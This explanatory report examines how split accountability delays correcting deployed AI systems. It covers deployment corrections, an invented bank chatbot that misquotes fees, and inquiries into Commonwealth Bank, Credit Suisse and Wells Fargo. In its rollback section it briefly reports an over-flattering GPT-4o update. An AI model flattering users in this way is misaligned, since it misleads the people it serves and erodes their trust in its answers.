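# Diffused accountability and delayed correction when AI systems misbehave inside organisations

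## What split accountability means and how a model's behaviour is corrected

Diffused accountability means that people or units in an organisation share a duty so that no single one has to answer for whether it is done. Political theorists and ethicists developed the idea with ministries, banks and oil companies in mind. It applies to artificial intelligence because an AI system can start to behave badly after its release, and ending the harm then requires someone to notice the problem, someone to decide on a remedy and someone to put it in place. These people often work in different departments, and sometimes for different companies. The developer builds a model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and the deployer uses it on its own customers, staff or citizens.

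A correction is any action that ends or reduces the harmful behaviour. People disagree about who should be responsible for it. One answer is an accountable owner, a named person who must answer for whether the organisation corrects the problem, even when others do the work. Another is distributed review, in which several people or bodies examine a decision, with or without the power to veto it. An organisation can have both an accountable owner and distributed review.

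### Doing, answering and taking the blame

An engineer edits a chatbot's instructions, but the head of the department, who may never have seen those instructions, answers for what the chatbot tells customers. When a customer loses money, someone other than these two people may get the blame.

*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) distinguishes responsibility from accountability. People are responsible for what they personally do, and accountable for whatever happens within their area of control, even if they were not personally involved. Under the bank's own policy, an executive who delegated a task stayed accountable for it. Blame has further conditions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused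 it and were at fault in doing so.

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation, and the forum can question, judge and sometimes punish the actor. Anyone who sets up such a relation has to decide who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. An organisation can designate someone who did not cause the harm, because of their rank or their ability to explain it. Under this definition, a named owner whom nobody ever questions is not accountable in practice.

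When an automated system fails, the wrong people can be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position that absorbs liability for the failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An essay on AIhub adds that people in this position also regularly do unnoticed repair work, for which the AI system gets the credit. This can make a chatbot harder to correct, since staff who quietly fix its mistakes may leave no record that it makes any.

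### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave this difficulty its usual name, "the problem of many hands". Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejects the two standard responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, and judges each official separately.

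Thompson (2017) extends the argument to companies in *Designing Responsibility*. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or omission was a cause of it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because it would clear each person in turn, leaving no one responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. If a release needs one signature and two managers sign, each signature would have been necessary without the other, so both managers count as causes. Ignorance is also a weak excuse, because an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the particular mistake.

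Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. No one is clearly responsible for "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but someone may well be responsible for "the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well". Similarly, it may be easier to identify who should have tested a chatbot's fee answers after a price change than who is responsible for the chatbot misleading customers.

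Even so, the harm is often greater than the sum of the individual faults. To address this excess, Thompson proposes appointing particular people or groups to monitor how the organisation works and to change it, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. These overseers should be independent and well informed, but the two requirements conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from friendly colleagues. Thompson admits that the proposal also involves more people, though with more exact duties. The argument is philosophical, with illustrative cases. It gives good reason to think that assigning duties to particular people makes blame possible, but much less reason to think that doing so speeds up correction.

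In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing and listed four barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit for machine learning. The first, many hands, obscures who caused a harm. The second is that developers present software errors, or "bugs", as unavoidable, which obscures whether anyone was at fault. The third is that people use the computer as a scapegoat and lose sight of the humans who should answer for the harm. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company owns and sells software but disclaims the consequences in its terms of service. All four apply easily to language models. For example, a firm that blames a false answer on "hallucination", the tendency of such models to make things up, can be both presenting the error as unavoidable and using the model as a scapegoat.

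### The three lines of defence

Banks have a standard scheme for dividing such duties. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which now calls it the Three Lines Model. The first line is the managers who deliver products and services and are responsible for the risks that come with them. The second line is specialist functions such as risk and compliance, which advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line, internal audit, checks both and reports to the board independently of management. The IIA says first-line managers remain responsible for managing risk even where a chief risk officer reports directly to the board.

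*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the scheme to AI companies. The lead of a research project or the manager of a product would have day-to-day responsibility, and the executive in charge of research or products would have ultimate responsibility. In 2022, Schuett found no public evidence that big technology companies or AI laboratories had adopted the scheme. It was common elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it.

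The scheme's popularity is most of the case for it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and the objections are serious. Business managers profit from the risks they are supposed to contain. Risk staff may lack the skill to challenge them, or see only what the business chooses to show. A common complaint is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards criticised banks for blurring the lines of defence, and the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors welcomed its report's focus on accountability. AI adds a further difficulty, because the scheme gives a risk a clear owner when it belongs to one business unit, but a chatbot's behaviour usually depends on several units and an outside supplier.

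### Ways to correct a deployed model

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) draw on incident response in cybersecurity to sort the available measures into limits on who can use a model, how often they can access it, what it can do, and what it may be used for, with shutdown as the last resort. All of these require the developer to keep control of access, so the developer can enforce very little once anyone can download the model. Companies also change the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, and roll back models or programs to earlier versions.

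| Correction | Usual speed | What it can break | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Minutes to a day | Unrelated skills | Product team, at developer or deployer |
| Output filter | Hours if one exists, otherwise weeks | Harmless answers that resemble harmful ones | Developer's safety team; deployers can add their own |
| Restriction on users, features or uses | Minutes to hours | Service to legitimate users | Platform and policy teams |
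| Rollback | Hours to a few days | Improvements in the newer version | Engineers who run the servers |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Behaviour that was fine before | Research and training teams |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to switch off, far longer to agree on | Every application built on the model | Senior executives |

The speeds are rough, and the last column describes common practice, which varies by company. A deployer can normally change its prompt, add a filter or take its product offline. It can go back to an earlier model only if the developer still offers one.

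Changing a model's prompt is quick, but it is hard to limit the effects to the behaviour being corrected. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make its programming assistant, Claude Code, less wordy by adding a line to its prompt that set a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests after release showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company removed the line four days after adding it.

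Rollbacks are slower because engineers have to keep the service stable while they swap versions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), rolling back an over-flattering update to GPT-4o took about 24 hours. A fix may also arrive in stages if the model runs on several cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a fix for a fault that sent requests to the wrong servers. Deployment began on September 4 and reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16, but it was still unfinished on Amazon's when the company published its account.

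Withdrawing a model is technically simple but commercially damaging. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it. They expect companies to hesitate more once other businesses have built on a model, since a shutdown breaks those customers' applications and may send them to a competitor. They recommend a "clear owner" for the whole process, possibly the security team that already watches for intrusions around the clock. The advice is sensible, though it rests on an analogy with cybersecurity and not on a comparison of AI companies with and without such an owner. The owner also needs stop authority, which is the right to pause or roll back a system without first getting anyone else's agreement.

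### When a rollback does not help

Rolling back to an earlier version of a model removes a fault only if that version doesn't have it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where the earlier version did. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company noticed the rise in November 2025 but did not find it alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff then traced it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had given higher rewards to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, but the habit had spread to answers without it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause. The previous version had the same habit, so a rollback would not have removed it. OpenAI instead instructed GPT-5.5 to leave goblins out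 and removed the reward from training. This habit was harmless, but a harmful one could pass from version to version in the same way.

When the cause is unknown, engineers cannot tell which part to revert. The fault with the wordiness instruction lay in the prompt, and the drop appeared with both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so going back to the older model would not have helped. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, three separate bugs overlapped, each with different symptoms on different platforms, and together they looked like random variation. One surfaced when engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying error, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper one. The engineers eventually rolled back a change on one model as a precaution, although they had not been able to reproduce the fault there. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if it is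 unclear whether reverting would help, a developer may have to withdraw several earlier versions along with the current one.

### Three lags and a chatbot that misstates fees

The time that harmful behaviour lasts divides into three parts. Let *t*₀ be the moment it starts, *t*₁ the first recorded warning inside the organisation, *t*₂ the decision to correct and *t*₃ the moment the correction is fully in force. Then

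- detection lag = *t*₁ − *t*₀
- decision lag = *t*₂ − *t*₁
- execution lag = *t*₃ − *t*₂

If the system does harm at a steady rate *r*, the total harm is *r* × (*t*₃ − *t*₀), so a day's delay adds the same amount of harm whichever lag it occurs in.

Consider an invented bank whose chatbot runs on another company's model. On day 0 the bank replaces its flat fee for transfers abroad with two fees, £5 in the app and £15 in a branch, and the chatbot begins to quote £5 to everyone. It answers 2,000 questions about fees a day, of which 100 concern branch transfers and get the wrong answer. The developer updated the model the day before, but the update did not cause the error. The earlier version would also have taken the fee from the wrong row of the table once there were two fees.

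| Team | What it holds | Why it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Complaints and refunds | Treats each complaint as a single case |
| Chatbot product team | The system prompt | Has changed nothing |
| Pricing team | The fee schedule | The schedule is correct |
| Supplier management | The contract and the line to the developer | Needs examples to send |
| Compliance | The judgement whether the bank misled customers | Wants a count of those affected |
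| The developer's model team | Model versions and the rollback | Its own tests look normal |

Every reason in the last column is true. Customer service, product and pricing all belong to the first line of defence, so the rule that the first line owns the risk does not determine which of them owns it.

| Day | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong answers begin | Detection |
| 3 | A call-centre worker refunds a customer and closes the case as a misunderstanding | Detection |
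| 9 | An analyst notices a cluster of refunds and logs a possible chatbot fault | Detection ends |
| 10 | The product team finds its prompt unchanged and passes the case to pricing | Decision |
| 13 | Pricing confirms the schedule and suspects the model update | Decision |
| 16 | Supplier management asks the developer for a rollback; the developer asks for examples | Decision |
| 21 | The head of digital banking orders the bot to stop quoting fees and link to the fee page | Decision ends |
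| 23 | The new instruction goes live in the app | Execution |
| 26 | The website, on a separate release schedule, gets it too | Execution ends |

The lags lasted 9, 12 and 5 days, during which the bot gave as many as 2,600 wrong answers. The refund on day 3 lengthened the detection lag because it satisfied the customer and left no warning. The decision lag grew each time a team concluded it was not at fault and passed the case on. Those teams were looking for the cause, but the eventual correction did not require knowing it, so the bot could have stopped quoting fees on day 9. If the developer had agreed to the rollback, the bank would have waited for it while the bot kept misquoting fees.

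With stop authority, the analyst could have eliminated the decision lag and prevented about 1,200 wrong answers. But the analyst's only evidence on day 9 was a cluster of refunds. A reviewer in that position risks either a missed correction, which leaves harmful behaviour in place, or a false stop, which halts harmless behaviour. If the customers really had misunderstood, and the bank had taken the same 12 days to establish that, the pause would have prevented the chatbot from answering 24,000 questions correctly.

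## Bank inquiries: Commonwealth Bank, Credit Suisse and Wells Fargo

The invented bank took 26 days to stop its chatbot from misquoting a fee, but real banks have taken years to deal with problems that several of their departments knew about. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Credit Suisse and Wells Fargo, investigators later read the internal emails and minutes and questioned the people involved. Many problems at Commonwealth Bank had no clear owner. At Credit Suisse, two executives jointly ran a business, and neither thought he was responsible for managing a crucial part of it. At Wells Fargo, one powerful executive was in charge of the problem and resisted anyone who tried to look into it.

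### Problems without owners at Commonwealth Bank

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, commissioned the inquiry into Commonwealth Bank in August 2017, after scandals that included money-laundering breaches and the mis-selling of insurance. APRA appointed a panel of three, Laker and colleagues, who had a little over six months to complete the inquiry. APRA staff and consultants from Oliver Wyman did much of the fieldwork. They interviewed directors and employees, read board and committee papers, surveyed staff and traced several problems through the bank's records.

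The bank was better at finding problems than at fixing them. Over the three years to June 2017, the time taken to resolve issues that internal audit rated "High" or "Very High" rose from 200 to 275 days. Internal audit also found that business units had left part of the risk in place in 12% of the audit issues they closed in the first half of 2016, and in 8% in the second half.

Split accountability is only one possible reason for the slowdown. The number of material issues had grown by 44% in 11 months, and the auditors noted that the volume was putting staff under pressure. Part of the growth came from an improvement: employees had begun to log more of the problems they saw. Laker and colleagues plausibly blame the backlog on directors and senior executives who did not follow up, but a bank that gets better at detecting problems will also have a larger backlog for a while.

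One set of control gaps took more than six years to close. Managers knew of the gaps in December 2011 but did not act until APRA required them to a year later. An outside firm pointed out the same weaknesses in April 2013, and the bank began a repair project the next month. It ended the project in January 2015, even though internal audit had reported too little evidence that some gaps were closed, and resumed it only after a failed audit that October. A March 2018 report confirmed that the work was complete. Because managers had known of the gaps from the start, the whole delay counts as decision and execution lag. Reviewers from outside the business unit prompted both the start and the restart of the work, which supports distributed review, at least when the reviewers can compel a response.

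The clearest case of a missing owner is the system in which the bank recorded collateral, such as the mortgages that secure its loans. Business units and head-office functions all used it. In December 2014, after APRA had recommended an audit, internal auditors reported that the system had lacked a business owner since it was introduced in 2006 and that managers had done little to check its records. During 2015 staff diagnosed the faults and wrote a detailed business case for an upgrade, but they still disagreed about who should own the system. The dispute went to the executive committee, where the chief executive made two senior managers jointly accountable. The bank then upgraded the system over 2016 and early 2017.

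The repair therefore had two owners. For nine years the bank had lacked someone senior enough to settle the argument, and the case supports that explanation at least as well as the view that every system needs a single owner. The experience did not prompt the bank to look for similar gaps. In September 2017 internal auditors found that the system for monitoring credit exposure on derivatives had no single owner either.

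That same month, a committee that decided whether to cut executives' bonuses considered another failure. An analysis of the failure's causes had concluded that no person or team could be held accountable, because the process was too complex and had built up over many years. The committee rejected this excuse, reasoning that many of the bank's processes crossed several units and that accepting complexity as an explanation would leave nobody accountable for any of them. Thompson rejects the excuse "someone else would have done it" for the same reason.

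Under Commonwealth Bank's version of the three lines of defence, business units owned the risks they created, but senior people disagreed about what this meant. A member of the executive committee told the inquiry that the risk function was responsible for complying with money-laundering law, as it was running the project to achieve compliance. Several heads of business units had serious concerns about weaknesses in their own areas between 2014 and 2016, and internal audit gave the bank a failing rating on the subject three times, but the executives concerned did not act as though the risk was theirs.

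Laker and colleagues also criticise the bank's habit of seeking consensus. The bank's own executives noted in July 2017 that staff tended to "over consult" because it was unclear which forum could decide. This uncertainty is a problem for distributed review as well as for ownership. Several committees can usefully examine the same proposal, but staff need to know which one makes the final decision.

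### The deposit machines' unsent reports

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank began installing machines that counted cash and credited it to an account immediately, so that it could be transferred within Australia or abroad. Australian law requires banks to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the government's financial-crime agency, within ten business days. The bank's software recognised such deposits by two transaction codes. In November 2012 staff clarified a message that customers saw in online banking by giving some of the machines' deposits a third code. Nobody added the new code to the process that selected transactions to report to AUSTRAC.

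The Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), the judgment that set Commonwealth Bank's penalty, records 53,506 late reports between November 2012 and September 2015. The late reports covered about 95% of the reportable deposits made through the machines and involved A$624.7 million. About A$17.5 million of that was linked to money-laundering syndicates that the police were pursuing.

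The bank nearly found the fault after 11 months. *Zonia Holdings Pty Ltd v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited (No 5)* (2024), a Federal Court of Australia judgment in a shareholder lawsuit, reconstructs what happened from emails. In August 2013 a compliance executive preparing for an AUSTRAC audit asked whether the bank was reporting the machines' cash deposits. An analyst confirmed that it was, but was unsure about deposits that combined cash and cheques. The executive also asked about deposits made with other banks' cards, and alerted the group's risk function. On 19 September colleagues replied that the bank was reporting both kinds of deposit, and the executive told the risk function there was no issue.

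Staff then chose two deposits to check, one of A$10,000 and one of A$10,500. On 10 October the analyst found that the bank had reported neither, and that both carried the new code. The next day a colleague asked the analyst to summarise whether there was an issue, what it was and who should be responsible for it. The analyst replied with questions for the team renewing the cash machines. The analyst also described the reporting process as "performing as expected", but warned that if the new code should have counted as cash, "that's a bigger issue". By 24 October the staff involved had concluded that any fault lay in the systems supplying the data. They left the matter with the people responsible for those systems, who did nothing.

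On 11 August 2015 AUSTRAC asked for the reports on two other deposits. The bank could not find them. It traced the fault to the missing code, told AUSTRAC on 8 September and had filed the overdue reports by 24 September. The judge thought that further investigation in 2013 would probably have exposed the fault. The evidence contained no explanation of why nobody had investigated further.

The case closely resembles that of the invented bank. The reporting process worked as its designers had intended, so the people who looked after it could truthfully call it sound. The missing reports also amounted to only about 2.3% of all those the bank sent to AUSTRAC, which may be why the totals did not reveal the fault. But at the real bank, someone asked outright who should own the problem, and nobody took it on.

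The bank had also received an earlier warning. In February 2011 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reviewed its system for spotting suspicious transactions, which is separate from the one for reporting large cash deposits. PwC reported that different teams looked after separate stages, that accountabilities were "not always clear", and that teams had sometimes changed the process without consulting everyone affected. The bank made the same kind of mistake with the new code 21 months later. Despite the unclear accountabilities, PwC had judged the system well developed compared with those of other Australian institutions.

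Another fault in the bank's anti-money-laundering controls began in October 2012, when an error in merging data left a field blank for some accounts with links to employees. The blank field switched off part of the automatic monitoring. The fault affected 778,370 accounts for varying periods. In June 2014 an employee writing new monitoring rules noticed the blank field and reported it, and the problem received an incident number.

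| | Unsent reports | Unmonitored accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | November 2012 | October 2012 |
| First recorded warning | October 2013 | June 2014 |
| What staff did with the warning | Discussed it by email and left it with another team | Logged it as an incident |
| Repair begins | August 2015, after AUSTRAC asked | September 2014 at the latest |
| Repair complete | September 2015 | September 2016 |
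| Detection lag | 11 months | 20 months |
| Decision lag | 22 months | At most 3 months |
| Execution lag | About 6 weeks | About 2 years |

The dates for the unsent reports assume that the analyst's summary was a warning. The judge found that nobody at the time had established that reports were missing, and if the summary is therefore not counted as a warning, the detection lag was 33 months and the decision lag almost nothing. The logged fault led to a decision much sooner, but the employee who found it had identified an actual error, whereas the analyst had only two odd deposits and a suspicion. Even after that decision, correcting every account took two years, because the update for active accounts ran gradually and staff had to correct the inactive ones by hand.

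The machines had another weakness, which the bank did know about. Anyone with a card could pay in up to A$20,000 at a time, as often as they liked, without identifying themselves. In the statement of agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), the bank admitted that it had installed the machines without the required assessment of their money-laundering risk. By July 2015 it had evidence that criminals were laundering several million dollars through them. It assessed the risk that month and rated it high, but added no new controls. In December 2015 AUSTRAC warned banks that the lack of a daily limit on such deposits was a "significant vulnerability". Commonwealth Bank introduced its first daily limits, for personal accounts, in November 2017, 28 months after its assessment.

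A deposit limit was a quick restriction of a kind that a company can also place on a misbehaving model. The bank had a reason to hesitate, because before the launch it had considered a cap of less than A$10,000 per deposit and feared that criminals would split their cash into smaller sums. A daily limit per account largely avoids this problem. Meanwhile, the bank relied on its monitoring to catch suspicious deposits, and cited the number of suspicious transactions it was reporting as a sign that the controls worked. Monthly deposits grew from A$868,825 through five machines in May 2012 to about A$1.7 billion through 805 machines in May 2017.

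The court ordered the bank to pay A$700 million. The bank and AUSTRAC had attributed A$125 million of that to the late reports and A$180 million to the failures to assess and control the machines' risks. The court accepted that none of the breaches was deliberate.

It was harder to hold individuals to account. In November 2016 the committee on bonuses found that the executives accountable for the machines' design and installation had left, and that few documents survived to show who had decided what. Laker and colleagues criticise the committee for concentrating on who had performed which task instead of asking which senior leaders were accountable for the result. The board later held the chief executive and the heads of the business units collectively accountable. The shareholders claimed that the bank should have told the market about its failings. Their claim depended partly on what the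 bank's officers knew, and the employees who had discussed the two deposits in 2013 were, in the judge's words, "many levels below 'officer' level". The Federal Court of Australia rejected the claim, and the High Court also ruled for the bank, according to Australasian Lawyer's *High Court rules for Commonwealth Bank in shareholders' continuous disclosure class actions* (2026).

### Did Commonwealth Bank's reforms last?

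After the inquiry, Commonwealth Bank gave APRA a legally binding undertaking to carry out the panel's recommendations. Australia had meanwhile passed a law that made banks name the executives accountable for key risks. In September 2021 the independent reviewer, the consultancy Promontory, confirmed that the bank had carried out every recommendation.

The bank later hired the same firm to check whether the changes had lasted. Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026), named after the bank's Remedial Action Plan, concludes that they had in all 15 areas it examined. The bank's staff said the new arrangements made problems less likely to go unnoticed. Promontory also thought new ways of working had made accountability clearer and decisions more effective.

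This is weak evidence that the bank now corrects problems faster. Promontory was in effect checking whether its own earlier verdict still held, on behalf of the company it was assessing. It relied on information from the bank, meetings over several weeks and observation of several risk committees, and the bank's representatives checked a draft for factual errors. The published summary contains no figure comparable to the 275 days. Even if resolution times have fallen, it would be hard to attribute the fall to clearer ownership, because the bank also hired more compliance staff, spent heavily on new systems and changed its leadership.

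### Credit Suisse: many reviewers and no deadline

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted. The bank's board appointed four directors from across the group to investigate with the law firm Paul, Weiss. Over three months, they held more than 80 interviews and collected more than 10 million documents and other data. They published their findings as Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

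Archegos used contracts called swaps to bet on share prices without buying the shares. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any gains on the shares, and the client pays the bank for any losses. The bank asks for a deposit, known as margin, in case the client cannot pay. Archegos's margin averaged about 20% of the value of its positions until 2019, when Credit Suisse agreed to a standard rate of 7.5%. The deposit was fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller percentage of each position as prices rose.

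Credit Suisse had two main limits on how much it could lose if Archegos defaulted. One capped "potential exposure", an estimate of the largest loss excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. The other, the "scenario" limit, capped the loss in an imagined market crash. Archegos repeatedly exceeded both.

| Date | Limit | Exposure | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $20 million (potential exposure) | Over $200 million | Risk staff asked the business whether it was comfortable with the deposits, and it was |
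| July 2020 | $250 million (scenario) | $828 million | The business and risk staff discussed higher deposits, then let the matter drop |
| August 2020 | $20 million (potential exposure) | Just under $530 million | Archegos went on a list of clients over the limit |
| September 2020 | $250 million (scenario) | Nearly $500 million | Risk staff had agreed to measure Archegos against a milder crash |

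Early in 2021 Credit Suisse's risk function lowered Archegos's credit rating and raised both of its limits. Distrust of the potential exposure figures partly explains this, because business and risk staff had come to doubt them after the bank changed its calculation method in January 2020. But the scenario figures also showed large limit breaches.

Credit Suisse lost $214 million on the hedge fund Malachite in March 2020, and one of its responses was to create a monthly committee to examine clients that brought large risks for little revenue. The committee's members included the investment bank's chief risk officer, its chief operating officer and the head of the equities division. They had a chance to intervene when they discussed Archegos at their first meeting, in September 2020. They asked the risk staff to report any changes and return to the subject at a future meeting, but they set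 no deadline and did not discuss Archegos again for nearly six months. The committee had been created in response to a failure of oversight, but it behaved much like the bank's existing oversight bodies.

On March 8, 2021, the committee made the head of the business's own risk unit responsible for moving Archegos to deposits that adjusted to its changing risks, with a target date in April. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank was to ask Archegos for another $250 million. The executive had spent years selling the bank's services to Archegos before taking charge of risk. In February, software engineers had told this executive that the bank's existing rules for adjustable deposits would require $3 billion more from Archegos. The executive asked an analyst for more lenient rules, which lowered the figure to about $1.3 billion. Investigators found no evidence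 that the risk function learned of the $3 billion figure.

Archegos ignored the proposal and cancelled three calls about it in its last week. Between March 11 and 19 the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in surplus deposits, with the approval of both the business's risk unit and the independent risk function. The bank declared Archegos in default on March 26, 18 days after the committee had named an owner. That is a short time to test any arrangement, and by then Archegos might not have been able to pay. Still, the episode is a reason to doubt that naming an owner is enough when that person is used to taking the client's side.

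The two co-heads of Prime Services, the business that served hedge funds, ranked above the owner. Credit Suisse's investigators found that neither believed he "owned" the American swaps business, and that neither actively managed it. Both held other posts as well and received more reports than they could absorb. The new committee did not include them as members or invite them when it discussed Archegos. The traders denied any responsibility for credit risk and relied entirely on the risk unit. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos on March 24, two days before the default.

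Credit Suisse is the clearest case of diffused accountability in the three inquiries, because two people held the same job and each left part of it undone. This confusion may not have caused the loss, however. The investigators also describe a business that put short-term profit first and cut headcount, with managers who avoided difficult conversations and staff who lacked experience. A single head with the same incentives might have been just as lenient.

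The bank also had a power close to stop authority, because its contract with Archegos allowed it to demand larger deposits at three days' notice and to end the swaps on any day. Nobody used these rights, because the business feared losing the client. When risk staff suggested asking for another $1 billion in February 2021, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Junior risk staff had been warning that the deposits were too small, but their seniors did not press the point.

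### Wells Fargo: an owner nobody could challenge

For years, Wells Fargo branch employees opened accounts that customers did not want, and sometimes had not authorised, to meet sales goals. After regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney announced settlements with the bank in September 2016, its independent directors formed a committee of four from among themselves to investigate. The law firm Shearman & Sterling conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, while the consultancy FTI Consulting analysed the bank's data. The investigation produced Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

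It was clear at Wells Fargo who was in charge. Carrie Tolstedt led the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, from 2007. The company encouraged division heads to run a business "like you own it". She and her head of planning and finance were responsible for the sales goals, which she could have lowered or abolished.

The division had evidence that the goals were too high. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Regional managers complained that the goals led to sales of products nobody needed. The division's leaders called their targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them, but they blamed dishonest employees and poor local managers instead. Tolstedt made some changes, such as slowing the growth in the goals from 2013, but these were small and late. One witness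 said Tolstedt had been "scared to death" that ending an annual January sales drive would hurt the figures for the whole year.

According to the directors, Tolstedt disliked challenge and resisted scrutiny from outside the division. They said she and the division's risk officer worked to keep problems from reaching the board, including by withholding the number of employees dismissed for sales violations. The directors thought she probably wanted freedom to solve the problem in her own way and did not mean to encourage misconduct. They had to infer this because, on her lawyers' advice, she declined to be interviewed.

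Other departments each had some of the information. Human resources held records of complaints and dismissals but never combined them to look for a pattern. Lawyers dealt with one case at a time. Internal audit tested the controls, found most of them effective and did not think it was its job to ask why people were cheating. The division's risk managers answered mainly to the division, and the company's chief risk officer could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt. Executives who recognised that the problem was serious still left her to correct it, as did the chief executive, John Stumpf, who admired her and believed in the sales model.

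The case is therefore evidence against making one person responsible for a problem and also letting them decide who may examine it. Tolstedt had more authority to correct the fault than anyone else below the chief executive, but she had a strong interest in not doing so, because her success depended on the sales that the goals produced. A product manager whose bonus depends on how many people use a chatbot would be in a similar position if the chatbot had to be restricted. Under Bovens's definition, Tolstedt was hardly accountable, since no forum questioned her effectively until 2015. Wells Fargo is not a pure example of concentrated responsibility, because the control departments also each left the problem to someone else. But they knew that Tolstedt was supposed to act, and they wrongly trusted her to do so.

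The board was slow too. Managers first listed sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" in its papers in February 2014, after newspaper articles about branches in Los Angeles. The board's risk committee asked how many employees the bank had dismissed across the division, but in May 2015 it heard a figure of 230, which was far below the total. The directors write that they learned only from the September 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people between January 2011 and March 2016. Within days of the settlements, the bank announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches.

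The same report qualifies the directors' account of what they didn't know. In May 2016 the board's audit committee received accurate dismissal figures for two of those years, 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015. The directors learned the full total in September, but some had known for four months that dismissals ran into the thousands.

To prevent a repetition, Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from its divisions into a central risk department during 2016, with another 1,100 to follow. They would no longer report to the people whose decisions they examined. The board also dismissed five senior executives for cause, including Tolstedt, and cut or reclaimed more than $180 million in pay.

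### How far to trust inquiry reports

Inquiries begin after something has gone badly wrong, so they examine only failures. Suppose that half of all large banks have important systems with no clear owner. About half of the banks that suffer a scandal would have them too, even if ownership had no effect on how quickly banks fixed problems. An investigator would often find the gap and could easily mistake it for the cause. Ruling this out would require looking for the same gaps in banks that corrected their problems promptly, which none of the three inquiries did.

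Laker and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They compare Commonwealth Bank's procedures with "better practice" at other banks, although better procedures do not necessarily mean faster repairs. They also quote the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, which observed that banks whose business leaders felt accountable for their own risks did better in the financial crisis than banks that shared accountability among several units. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is a supervisor's observation rather than a controlled study, and it concerns how well banks survived a crisis, not how fast they corrected mistakes.

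"Lack of accountability" is also an easy diagnosis to make after the event. An investigator can blame any problem that stayed open for years on a lack of ownership, because nobody made sure it was closed. This explains the delay only if there is separate evidence that people were unsure whose job it was. There is such evidence for the Credit Suisse co-heads, but it comes from interviews held after a loss of $5.5 billion, when each had good reason to say that someone else was responsible for the business.

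The sponsor of each inquiry also had its own interests to protect. The Wells Fargo directors were judging their own board, and their committee was also advising on whether the company should pursue legal claims that shareholders had demanded. They did criticise the board for centralising the risk function too late, accepting vague plans from managers and not pressing Stumpf hard enough to replace Tolstedt, but these faults were mild compared with those they found in Tolstedt. At Credit Suisse, the board's committee placed the failure in the investment bank and stressed that executives had not told the board about Archegos, which may well be true but is also the most convenient conclusion for a board.

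The Commonwealth Bank panel was independent of the bank but not of APRA, the regulator that had supervised it. APRA appointed the panel and lent it staff, and Laker, one of its members, had chaired APRA until 2014. The terms of reference covered failings within the bank. The panel's report mostly presents APRA as the outsider that forced the bank to act, yet the control gaps that APRA ordered the bank to address in December 2012 were still open five years later. A panel with a wider brief might have asked why APRA tolerated the delay.

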